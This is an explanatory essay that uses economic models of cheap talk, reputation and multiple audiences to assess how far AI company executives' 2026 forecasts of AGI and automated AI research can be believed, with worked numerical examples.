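# How Far to Believe AI Executives' Timeline Claims: Cheap Talk, Reputation, Costly Signals and Verification

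## Forecasts from people with a stake in the answer

A timeline claim is a public statement about when artificial intelligence will reach a named level of ability. Executives at leading AI companies make many such claims in essays, interviews and company announcements, and governments, investors and people choosing a career have to decide how much weight to give them. This is difficult because the person who knows most about a question often gains from one particular answer to it. Economists have studied this problem for more than forty years, and their models show fairly precisely when an interested party's statements are informative.

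### What the executives have claimed

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how heavily its own researchers now rely on AI. OpenAI also said it had met a smaller goal, an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

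Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His forecast depends on scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve as developers use more computing power on them. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if these laws "continue for only a year or two longer", the probable result is powerful AI, his name for a system he also likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By November, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, Anthropic was telling reporters that its future models might soon cross the company's threshold for recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the building of better AI), though its current models had not.

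Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind and has chaired it since August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. "It's soon," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Press reports, including Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, put his new forecast at two to three years, but that figure is the reporters' paraphrase. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June, at Stanford, he said three to five. On these figures, the latest date in his forecast moved from mid-2031 to late 2029, some twenty months earlier, between June and October. Kanchwala notes, however, that outlets disagree about what he had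 said before.

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, made the boldest claim of the four. In a post on 31 August 2026, he predicted that by "the end of next year", meaning December 2027, AI would be superhuman at every digital task, leaving out only work that involves "shaping atoms". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and set it beside a similar one from April 2024.

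These four dates are for different milestones, so they agree less than they seem to. An automated AI researcher could exist without AGI, and software that does anything digital at a superhuman level would presumably exceed both. Kanchwala observes that when people define the milestone differently, their agreement on a date does not prove the date right.

### Would they say it anyway?

People often respond to such claims by saying that executives have a financial reason to make them, whatever they believe. Anthropic, for example, has filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He also found that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. When executives at a company in this position forecast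 that AI will soon do AI research, they are also forecasting that their business will succeed.

OpenAI attracts the same suspicion. In June 2026 it published a roadmap that named March 2028, and on the same day it confidentially filed draft papers for its own share offering. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence (*奥特曼押注2028*, 2026). The timing may have been deliberate, but the filing cannot have produced the date, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already presented March 2028 as the target in autumn 2025, as The Decoder reported at the time. A determined sceptic will answer that OpenAI was completing a corporate restructuring that autumn, and that such a company always has some reason to announce good news.

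In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) worried that AI companies that talk about the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", that is, promoting what one has money in. The passage is disarming, but either an honest executive or a shrewd one might have written it.

The opposite reaction starts from the fact that executives see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders do not. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hassabis told his staff in August that AGI was close at hand, he pointed to progress on Gemini 4, a model the public had not yet seen. OpenAI's September post gives examples of internal data. Before June 2026, the company's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) ran for fewer total hours than its human researchers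 worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents still did very little high-level planning. Outsiders could not have measured any of this, while executives could watch it change month by month before publishing it.

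That access helps more with assessing the present than with forecasting a date. OpenAI itself cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as fast as these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Getting from 3.1 agent-workdays in August 2026 to an automated researcher in March 2028 requires extrapolating over nineteen months, and insiders probably have a much smaller advantage in doing that than in judging what the newest model can do today.

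Both reactions can be right, since one concerns the speaker's motive and the other his knowledge. A speaker may know a great deal, but his claim tells the listener nothing if he would have said the same thing had he known the opposite to be true.

### A salesman and a customer

A shop sale illustrates the terms economists use for this. A customer is choosing between a cheap washing machine and an expensive one. The salesman, unlike the customer, has seen which machines come back for repair. The salesman is the *speaker* and the customer is the *listener* ("sender" and "receiver" in the technical literature). The *state* is the fact the speaker knows more about, here whether the cheap machine will last. The *message* is whatever he says about it, such as "I'd avoid the cheap one."

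A salesman who earns a larger commission on an expensive machine would like to sell it even to some customers who would be better off with a cheap one. *Bias* is the gap between what a speaker wants the listener to do or believe and what would be best for the listener. A salesman on a flat wage has almost none, while one who lives on commission may have a lot.

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of speaking and interpreting in which neither side gains by changing its own part. Suppose the salesman warns everybody off the cheap machine, and customers, having worked this out, ignore him and buy based on what they already knew. He gains nothing by warning more selectively, since they ignore him, and they gain nothing by listening, since he warns everybody. This pattern is stable and fools nobody, but customers never learn what the salesman knows about repairs. A better pattern can hold if disappointed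 customers return their machines and the shop then takes back the commission. The salesman may then do best to warn only when the cheap machine really is bad, in which case customers do well to listen.

With timeline claims, the executive is the speaker, the claim is the message, and the state is how near the named level of AI is. The listener is anyone who must decide what to believe or do about the claim. The fit is imperfect. Unlike the salesman, who more or less knows the state, the executive only knows more about it than the listener does. The executive also speaks to investors, regulators, recruits and rivals all at once, so even the direction of the executive's bias is less obvious than the salesman's.

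### What a statement is worth

Bayes' rule turns the question of how far to believe somebody into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim is false.

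Suppose a customer thinks there is a 25% chance that the cheap machine is bad. The salesman warns 90% of customers when it is bad and 60% when it is fine, a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. His warning moves the odds that it is bad from 1 to 3 up to 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability from 25% to 33%. A friend who repairs washing machines would warn the customer 90% of the time if the machine were bad and 10% of the time if it were good, a ratio of 9. The same warning from the friend raises the odds to 9 to 3, or a probability of 75%.

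If the salesman instead warns 90% of customers in both cases, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. Any statement that a speaker makes equally often whether it is true or false also has a ratio of 1, and should not change the odds either.

People who distrust executives sometimes go too far and treat a biased speaker's claim as evidence that it is false. That makes sense only if they think the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false. If Musk would promise superhuman AI by the end of next year in any circumstances, then hearing him promise it is no reason to think it is either nearer or further away.

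A salesman's silence is also evidence. When the first salesman, the one with the ratio of 1.5, does not warn a customer, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or one quarter, and the customer's 25% falls to about 8%. We learn more when someone leaves out a claim they nearly always make than when they make it. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who pushed a date back without being forced to might deserve more attention than one who brought it forward.

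The ratio also depends on which statement is being assessed. McDowell (2026) recounts from the Stanford conversation that Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with the plan "Step one: Solve intelligence", followed by using it to solve everything else. He repeated this almost word for word in October 2026. Since he said it both when AGI was many years off and when he believed it was close, the slogan is little help in telling which is the case. His move from a forecast of three to five years to one of two to three is different because he did not make it in 2010. Whether it deserves a ratio well above 1 depends on how readily he would have made it if the recent models had disappointed him.

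The two reactions differ on how likely an executive is to make the claim when it is false, a probability nobody observes directly. "They would say this anyway" means that executives are as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true. The argument from access is that they are less likely to make it when it is false, because what they see inside the company affects what they say.

### Four ways to be wrong

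A false timeline claim can be a lie, an exaggeration or a sincere error. Suppose an executive announces AGI for 2028. If she privately expects it no earlier than the 2050s, she is lying. If she expects it in 2030, she is exaggerating a belief she really holds. If she expects it in 2028 and it comes in 2040, she has made a sincere error. She could also avoid being proved wrong by saying "soon", which is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

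The four call for different remedies. A listener can correct for an exaggeration of known size. If executives always gave dates two years too early, anyone could add two years, and the claim would be as informative as the plain truth. Exaggeration of unknown or varying size destroys information. Proof of the speaker's honesty doesn't help against sincere error, since she already means what she says. It would help to know how good her judgement is, and whether her earlier claims came true is one clue.

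Vagueness may be the most common of the four in this field, and a forecaster can be vague without being dishonest. OpenAI has kept the same target month, March 2028, since 2025, but has changed its description of what AI will be able to do by then. Pachocki described a fully autonomous AI researcher able to run independent research projects, according to The Decoder. Altman promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as quoted by Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. In the June 2026 roadmap, as 新智元 summarised it, AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff by March 2028. The September post describes the aim as an automated researcher that can work under human supervision. If agents were doing half of OpenAI's research in March 2028 under close direction, the June version would be true and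 Pachocki's would be false.

Musk's forecasts vary in their dates as well as in the abilities they cover. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, reported him as saying in July 2026 that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years. Two months later Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported him as saying that it would be ahead of people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. The statements are compatible, since 2028 falls within the five years, but a listener who wants to know what Musk expects has to pick one. Amodei has a different kind of leeway because his forecast is conditional. If powerful AI does not arrive on time, he can say that the scaling laws did not hold.

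### How an interested claim can still inform

A claim from somebody with a stake can have a ratio above 1 for any of four reasons. If the speaker's interests overlap enough with the listener's, he has less reason to mislead and can pass on at least a rough version of what he knows. If he expects to need to be believed again next year, he may avoid a false claim today to protect his reputation. He may also face a penalty for exaggerating, or take an action that would be too expensive for anyone who did not believe the claim, such as accepting a large bet. Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, and says that Musk never replied. Finally, if the speaker produces evidence that he could have withheld but could not have faked, the listener does not have to trust him.

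## Costless claims: what survives when interests only partly agree

Most timeline claims are *cheap talk*, economists' term for a message that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be checked by the listener at the time. When Hassabis told a newspaper that AGI was coming soon, the remark cost him nothing, and readers could not look at what he had seen. How much listeners can learn from such talk depends on how closely their interests match the speaker's.

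The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that costless talk has quite different effects between people with common interests than between opponents. According to Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory), the cases in between motivated the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Most later work on cheap talk starts from that model.

### A speaker who wants a little too much

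The state, t, is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener begins by thinking every value equally likely. The speaker sees t and says something. The listener then chooses an action, a, which is also a number. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action and what that side wanted:

listener's loss = (a − t)²

speaker's loss = (a − t − b)²

The listener wants to choose an action that matches the true state. The speaker wants that action to overshoot the state by b, the bias, and both know how large b is.

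For timelines, a high state means the milestone will come soon. The scale can be based on the listener's own expectations, so that a state of 0.9 is a date so early that the listener gave only a 10% chance to anything earlier. The action is the date the listener plans around when, for example, investing or choosing a degree. A bias of 0.05 means the executive wants people to act as though the milestone were five percentage points further up this scale than it is. The executive doesn't know the true date, but with squared losses his best estimate can stand in for the state. The reasoning still holds, though the exact numbers change because estimates bunch toward the middle.

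Exact honesty cannot last here. If the listener took precise numbers at face value, a speaker who saw 0.50 would report 0.55. If the listener knew this and subtracted 0.05, the speaker would report 0.60. Listeners therefore can't correct for a known exaggeration just by adding two years to every date, because once they do, executives have a reason to take off four.

Vaguer messages can remain credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the speaker divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value. The listener responds as if the true value were the interval's midpoint. To exaggerate, the speaker would have to report a different interval, which may move the listener's response further than even a biased speaker wants.

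The position of the cutoffs follows from one condition. Take three neighbouring cutoffs, x < y < z. A report of the lower interval produces the action (x + y)/2, and a report of the upper one produces (y + z)/2. A speaker whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise speakers just to one side of y would switch. He wants the action y + b, so y + b has to lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

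y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

This rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

### Why "soon" is the vaguest thing an executive can say

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side of that rule is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can sustain at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the others have lengths of 0.333 and 0.533, so the cutoffs are 0.133 and 0.467. If the three messages are "far off", "some way off" and "soon", the listener responds to them with actions of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73.

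An executive whose state is 0.40 wants the listener to act on 0.45. If he says "some way off", the listener acts on 0.30, which is 0.15 lower than he wants. If he says "soon", the listener acts on 0.73, which is 0.28 higher than he wants. So he truthfully says "some way off", although he would exaggerate a little if he could.

The three vague phrases remove about 81% of the listener's uncertainty, measured as variance. The true value falls in an interval of length L with probability L, which leaves a variance of L²/12, compared with 1/12 for the whole range. The share of the original variance that remains is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths, 0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³, or about 0.19.

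"Far off" narrows the date to the last 13% of the listener's range, while "soon" covers the first 53%. For a listener whose median date was 2035, "soon" could mean any time from next year to slightly after 2035. Suppose this listener mainly wants to know whether the milestone falls in the earliest tenth of the range. An executive who knows it does will always say "soon", but one who knows it doesn't will still say "soon" 48% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so hearing "soon" raises the listener's probability of such an early date from 10% to only 19%.

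The pattern gets more lopsided as the bias grows. The table gives the most informative equilibrium at each level of bias.

| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible | Share of the range covered by the "soonest" message | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% |

At b = 0.2 there is a single cutoff, at 0.1. The executive says "soon" nine times in ten, which rules out only the most distant tenth of the range. Nearly all of the 27% comes from the rare occasions when he says "far off". At b = 0.25 nothing he says makes any difference, although the two sides still agree that a nearer milestone calls for faster action, so their interests are only partly opposed.

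The speaker is also worse off. As Wolitzky points out, with squared losses the listener's average loss is the variance that remains after the message, and the speaker's is that amount plus b². Listeners who know the bias correct for it, so their action is right on average. Our executive with b = 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting the exact truth.

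Two of the model's assumptions matter for these figures. One is that the message arrives as the speaker sent it. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that if messages sometimes get garbled, both sides can do better at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two states, so a receiver who sees no pigeon can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty can make the sender willing to communicate when a reliable pigeon would not. Press coverage can garble timeline claims too, but the benefit depends on speakers choosing their messages to exploit the noise, and it would be optimistic to expect that.

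The other assumption, that the listener knows the speaker's bias b, is harder to accept when the speaker is an executive. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the speaker may or may not be biased. A speaker who shares the listener's interests can then convey the state exactly if it is low enough. For timelines, this means an unbiased executive could say exactly how far off AI was, provided it was far enough off.

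### Babbling, and which equilibrium people are in

*Babbling* is an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, as with the salesman who warns everybody and the customers who take no notice. It exists at every level of bias, including none, because neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. Dean (2017), in the Columbia University lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, gives a bomb disposal squad as an example of people with perfectly aligned interests. Even their babbling would meet the definition of an equilibrium.

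So the bias alone does not determine how informative a claim is. With b = 0.05, the claim can remove none of the variance (babbling), 72% of it (two intervals with a cutoff at 0.4) or 81% (the three intervals). The executive, the listener and the facts are the same in all three cases, and only the shared understanding of the words differs. The model does not require that understanding to match the dictionary, and Dean remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams.

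Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because, under fairly general conditions, both sides prefer it before the speaker learns the state. Economists have also looked for reasons to expect that equilibrium to occur. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap‐Talk Equilibria*, proposed a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the speaker with the lowest possible state does at least as well in it as he would if the listener knew his state. The rationale is that when everybody suspects a speaker of aiming too high, they should believe him if he admits to the lowest state.

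In the example, the speaker at state 0 wants an action of 0.05. If the listener knew his state, the action would be 0, which misses by 0.05. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5, a miss of 0.45, and the two-interval equilibrium leads to 0.2, a miss of 0.15, so in both cases he would rather reveal his state. The three-interval equilibrium leads to 0.067, a miss of less than 0.02, so he would rather not reveal it. Only this equilibrium passes the test, and Chen and colleagues proved that under a common regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals ever passes.

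In lecture slides also called *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) discusses a stricter test of this kind, based on credible neologisms. A neologism is a new statement outside the existing pattern, and it is credible if exactly the speakers it describes would gain from having listeners believe it. Sobel observes that such statements typically eliminate every equilibrium, including the informative ones, which leaves no prediction.

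Other arguments reach the most informative equilibrium by making the model slightly more realistic. They assume either that a few speakers always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe them, or that lying leaves speakers slightly worse off. They also assume that speakers use higher messages for higher states and that listeners respond to higher messages with higher actions. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same equilibrium by repeatedly discarding strategies that no sensible player would use, and also by letting players keep adjusting to each other. It too assumes that messages and actions are ordered this way. The assumption seems harmless for timelines, since hardly anyone says "decades away" to mean next year.

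Executives and the public may not have settled on a shared interpretation of these claims. If investors treat every forecast as advertising, executives have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the careless forecasts that follow confirm the investors' view. The belief that executives would say "soon" regardless can therefore be self-fulfilling. One symptom would be that executives never say anything weaker than "soon". In the three-interval equilibrium, by contrast, the executive says something weaker 47% of the time.

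### A speaker who wants the same belief whatever the truth

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker wants listeners to go only slightly further than the facts justify. This may describe Hassabis telling his own staff that AGI is close, since he might like them to hurry but would hardly want them to plan for the wrong decade. The model is a worse fit for an executive selling shares, who might want buyers to believe the earliest date they would find credible, whatever evidence he has seen. Economists call such preferences state-independent.

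According to Sobel, cheap talk can have influence only if speakers who know different things want different responses. The speaker with b = 0.05 meets this condition, since he wants an action of 0.15 when the state is 0.10 and 0.85 when it is 0.80. Job applicants do not, because they all want the job, however able they are. Sobel lists the labour market and claims about a product's quality as cases where the condition fails and cheap talk therefore has no influence.

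Costless claims about a single dimension convey nothing when the speaker always wants listeners to hold a higher belief. Suppose one message leads listeners to a belief of 0.3 and another leads them to 0.7. The speaker will always send the second, so listeners who notice this learn nothing from it, and their belief returns to 0.5. The same happens with any two different beliefs, because the speaker always prefers the higher one. An executive with a fixed wish to make AI seem near would likewise say "All of it is close" in every state, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

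Costless claims can still be informative when the speaker's interest does not point in one direction. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a stockbroker who earns a fee on every trade and does not care whether the client buys or sells. Suppose the client's ideal holding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, he currently holds 0.5, and the fee is 0.05 per unit traded. If the broker says the ideal is above the median, the client's estimate rises to 0.75 and, after allowing for the fee, he buys 0.2 units. If the broker says it is below, the client sells 0.2. The broker earns the same either way, so he has no reason to lie. A commentator who gains equal attention from "sooner than you think" and "later than you think" is in a similar position, but few AI executives are.

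### Comparing one technology with another

Indifference is much easier to find when the speaker knows about more than one thing. For example, the head of a company that makes both coding software and robots might want listeners to think that AI is about to master both kinds of work. In a simple model, each technology has a state from 0 (far off) to 1 (soon), and the two states are independent. The listener starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each, and the executive's payoff is the sum of the listener's two estimates.

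If the listener believed "all of it is close", both estimates would rise, so the executive says it whether or not it is true, and the listener ignores it. If he instead says "coding will be automated before robotics", a listener who believes him raises the estimate for coding to 2/3 and lowers the one for robotics to 1/3. The reverse claim swaps these estimates. They sum to 1 in both cases, so he gains nothing by misreporting the order.

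Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proved that some comparison of this sort is always available when there are at least two dimensions, the speaker's payoff does not depend on the state, and the listener knows that payoff. In their argument, a line divides the square of possible states, and the speaker reports which side the truth is on. As the line gradually turns through half a circle, the two sides change places, so a speaker who preferred to report the first side at the start prefers the second at the end. At some angle in between he must be indifferent, and there he has no reason to lie.

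The speaker often gains as well. In another of their examples, a seller has two products and the customer will buy at most one. If the seller says nothing, the customer buys with probability 1/2. Saying which product is better raises the probability to 2/3, and the customer also ends up with a better purchase. The seller gains because only one product needs to look good. An executive whose business plan needed both coding and robotics to arrive soon would do better to keep quiet than to compare them.

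Equal stakes are a special case, and unequal ones change what a comparison means. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a news network that gains four times as much when viewers take one scandal seriously as when they take another seriously. Put coding in place of the first scandal and robotics in place of the second. The executive would now always make the literal claim that coding comes first, because it pays him 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, while the reverse claim pays 2. For a comparison to be credible, the line has to turn until both reports pay the same. Working this out for independent, uniform states gives these estimates:

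- after the report that favours coding, 0.56 for coding and 0.26 for robotics;
- after the report that favours robotics, 0.44 for coding and 0.74 for robotics.

The listener learns a lot about robotics, where the executive has little at stake, but not much about coding. The report also can't be taken literally. With coding at 0.60 and robotics at 0.55, the equilibrium report favours robotics, even though coding is slightly nearer.

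"Coding will be automated before robotics" is therefore credible from someone with similar stakes in both, and more so from someone who mainly sells robots. If a company sells coding software and no robots, listeners should expect it to say roughly this whether or not it is true. Musk's August 2026 post makes a similar comparison by excluding work that requires "shaping atoms". His companies build robots, so this exception goes somewhat against his interests. The model supports giving weight to the exception, but not to the date he predicts.

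The same reasoning applies to claims about rivals. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a political campaign that wants to make the opponent look bad, but cares more about making its own candidate look good. In equilibrium, praise for its own candidate is credible because it also improves the opponent's image, and an attack on the opponent damages both. In this model, an executive who wants his laboratory to seem close to AGI and its competitors to seem far away could credibly say "we are close, and so are they". If he cares four times as much about how close his own laboratory seems as about how far away a competitor seems, this would raise the listener's estimate for his laboratory from 0.50 to 0.56 and the estimate for the competitor from 0.50 to 0.74.

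Comparisons can be very detailed. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that if the speaker's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, he can reveal almost everything on all but one dimension. The exception is the weighted sum itself, which stays wherever the listener's prior put it. This matters for AI because a listener could learn the order in which a dozen jobs will be automated, and roughly how large the gaps between them are, and still have no better idea of when any of it will start.

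### Making the favourite claim less reliable

Lipnowski and Ravid found a more general way for a speaker with a fixed motive to gain credibility. The speaker can make the self-serving message less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is which. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1, and 0 if he adopts neither. He will adopt a reform only if he thinks it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good, and at exactly 3/4 he is indifferent.

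If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, and he would stop listening. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 3/4 sure:

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

He is indifferent, so he follows it half the time, which gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. A recommendation of reform 1 is always correct and he always follows it, which also gives the think tank 1. The think tank no longer has a reason to misreport, and it does better than the 0 it would get by staying silent.

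The paper shows that such a speaker can reach a given payoff above what silence would bring only if some way of releasing the information would give him at least that much after every message. Revealing the truth would give the think tank 1 or 2, so it can secure 1 and no more. If the think tank could commit in advance to its slightly unreliable rule, the lawmaker would not need to hold back half the time, and the think tank's average payoff would be 5/3, which is 2/3 more than it can get through cheap talk.

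An investor choosing between a coding company and a robotics company could be in the lawmaker's position, with an adviser who prefers the coding investment but would rather see either one than neither. The investor should treat "coding" as a weak recommendation and "robotics" as a strong one. Crawford and Sobel's intervals have the same asymmetry, although their speaker has a different kind of motive. Lipnowski and Ravid find that talk helps neither side when only one reform is on the table, which corresponds to asking whether AI is close enough to invest in at all.

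### How fragile the comparisons are

All of these equilibria require the listener to know what the speaker wants, including how he weighs one issue against another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication can survive a little uncertainty about these preferences. For example, a salesman who may secretly favour either of two companies can still inform a customer if he knows about at least three products. They leave the general case open, and they cite a finding by Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász that, when the direction of a bias is uncertain, disclosing it always makes communication worse. This finding counts against the hope that executives can restore trust by declaring their interests.

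Wolitzky raises a different worry, that a small private preference could determine what the speaker says, because the speaker in these models reports the truth when he is exactly indifferent between messages. If the executive slightly enjoys talking about robots, or has just had lunch with the head of the robotics division, his message may reflect that rather than the facts. Wolitzky considers it an open question whether these equilibria are robust.

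Comparisons also become less reliable when the listener can reject every option. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who agrees with the listener about which option is best but is keener than the listener to see one chosen. Recommending some options is more likely to persuade the listener that acting is worthwhile, so the adviser leans toward those options even when another is better. The listener sometimes responds by rejecting them. An executive telling a cautious investor which use of AI will pay off first is similarly tempted to name the one that sounds most convincing.

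The most serious difficulty for timelines is that AI's abilities tend to advance together. In the working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin begin with a message like "x is low but y is high", which seems credible because half of it hurts the speaker. But if x and y are related, learning how they compare also reveals something about their overall level. Suppose that coding is most likely to come first when AI in general is advancing fast. A listener who hears "coding before robotics" might then estimate 0.8 for coding and 0.5 for robotics, a total of 1.3. A listener who hears "robotics before coding" might estimate 0.3 for coding and 0.4 for robotics, a total of 0.7. An executive with equal stakes in both would always say that coding comes first, because that produces the higher total, and the comparison would be as uninformative as "all of it is close".

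Levy and Razin's speaker has a very large bias but, like Crawford and Sobel's, still cares somewhat about the truth. They prove that when the conflict of interest is large enough, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence, and a slight change in the listener's prior, the speaker's weights or the direction of the bias eliminates them. In the published version, *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007), they conclude more generally that communication on one dimension often reveals information on others, and that this limits how much the speaker can convey.

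Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem still holds under correlation, because their speaker does not care about the truth at all and the two sides can always find another dividing line at which the totals are equal. They add that as a speaker cares less about the truth, his gain from breaking such an equilibrium shrinks toward zero. The disagreement is about whether a very small gain from lying is enough to make people lie. In either case, the listener has to know how the speed of AI progress affects the order in which AI takes over jobs, which is one of the things he hoped the executive would tell him.

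## Several audiences and several speakers

When an executive names a date in an interview, investors and regulators both hear it, and he may want them to believe different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say. The state has only two values, and each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to each value. The speaker's payoff is the sum of his payoffs from the two audiences.

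### Investors and regulators in the same room

Suppose the milestone is either near or far. If the audiences think it is near, investors put in a lot of money and regulators write strict rules. If they think it is far, investors put in little and regulators leave the company alone. The table gives invented numbers for what the executive gains in each case when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. A negative number means he would rather mislead that audience.

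| True state | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Far | −1 | +2 | +1 |

An audience can believe him only if neither number in its column is negative. If he spoke to each audience privately, he would tell investors "near" and regulators "far" in both states, so both would ignore him. They can believe him when he speaks publicly, because any lie that gains him something with one audience loses him more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from its union.

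But opposite temptations alone are not enough to keep the executive honest in public. If optimistic investors were worth 3 to him in both states, and lenient regulators were worth 2 in both, public honesty would gain him 1 when the milestone was near and lose him 1 when it was far, so he would always say "near". Mutual discipline requires investors to matter more to him than regulators when the milestone is near, and less when it is far. This is plausible for a company that could put billions to good use if it were close to powerful AI and would mostly waste them otherwise, but less so for a company far from its goal and short of cash, which may need optimistic investors most of all.

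A second audience can also remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the executive wants rules that fit the facts, so telling regulators the truth is worth +1 to him whether AI is near or not. Telling investors the truth is worth +3 if it is near and −2 if it is not. He would be honest with regulators in private. In public, the truth is worth +4 if AI is near and −1 if it is not, so he always says "near" and the regulators learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, and suggest that a letter of recommendation may be less honest if its subject will read it. If telling investors the truth were worth −0.5 instead of −2, adding regulators to the audience would make him honest with investors.

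In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately is also honest with both together. That result does not extend to richer settings. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that when the speaker can be any of three types, the speaker can sometimes convey information privately even when no public claim would be credible.

The executive may also prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay with the firm unless told that the other is getting it. The boss keeps both by revealing nothing. An executive is in the same position if investors are already buying and regulators are already waiting. Using the table's numbers, his payoff from silence is then 3 when the milestone is near and 2 when it is far, compared with 1 for an honest public statement. So an executive who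 volunteers a date probably thinks investors still need persuading, or does not much fear the regulators.

### Do strict rules hurt the companies or help them?

The table assumes that executives want to avoid strict rules, but many critics think the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorts their accusations into three stories. In one, companies call AI dangerous to make it sound impressive, on the reasoning that software able to kill everyone could also do office work. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments restrict AI to a few large, well-connected companies. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would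 face such accusations.

If strict rules help the company, the signs in the regulators' column reverse, and the public totals become +5 when the milestone is near and −3 when it is far. The executive then has a reason to say "near" to both audiences, so neither can believe him. Much of the argument about executives' motives is about whether strict rules help or hurt their companies.

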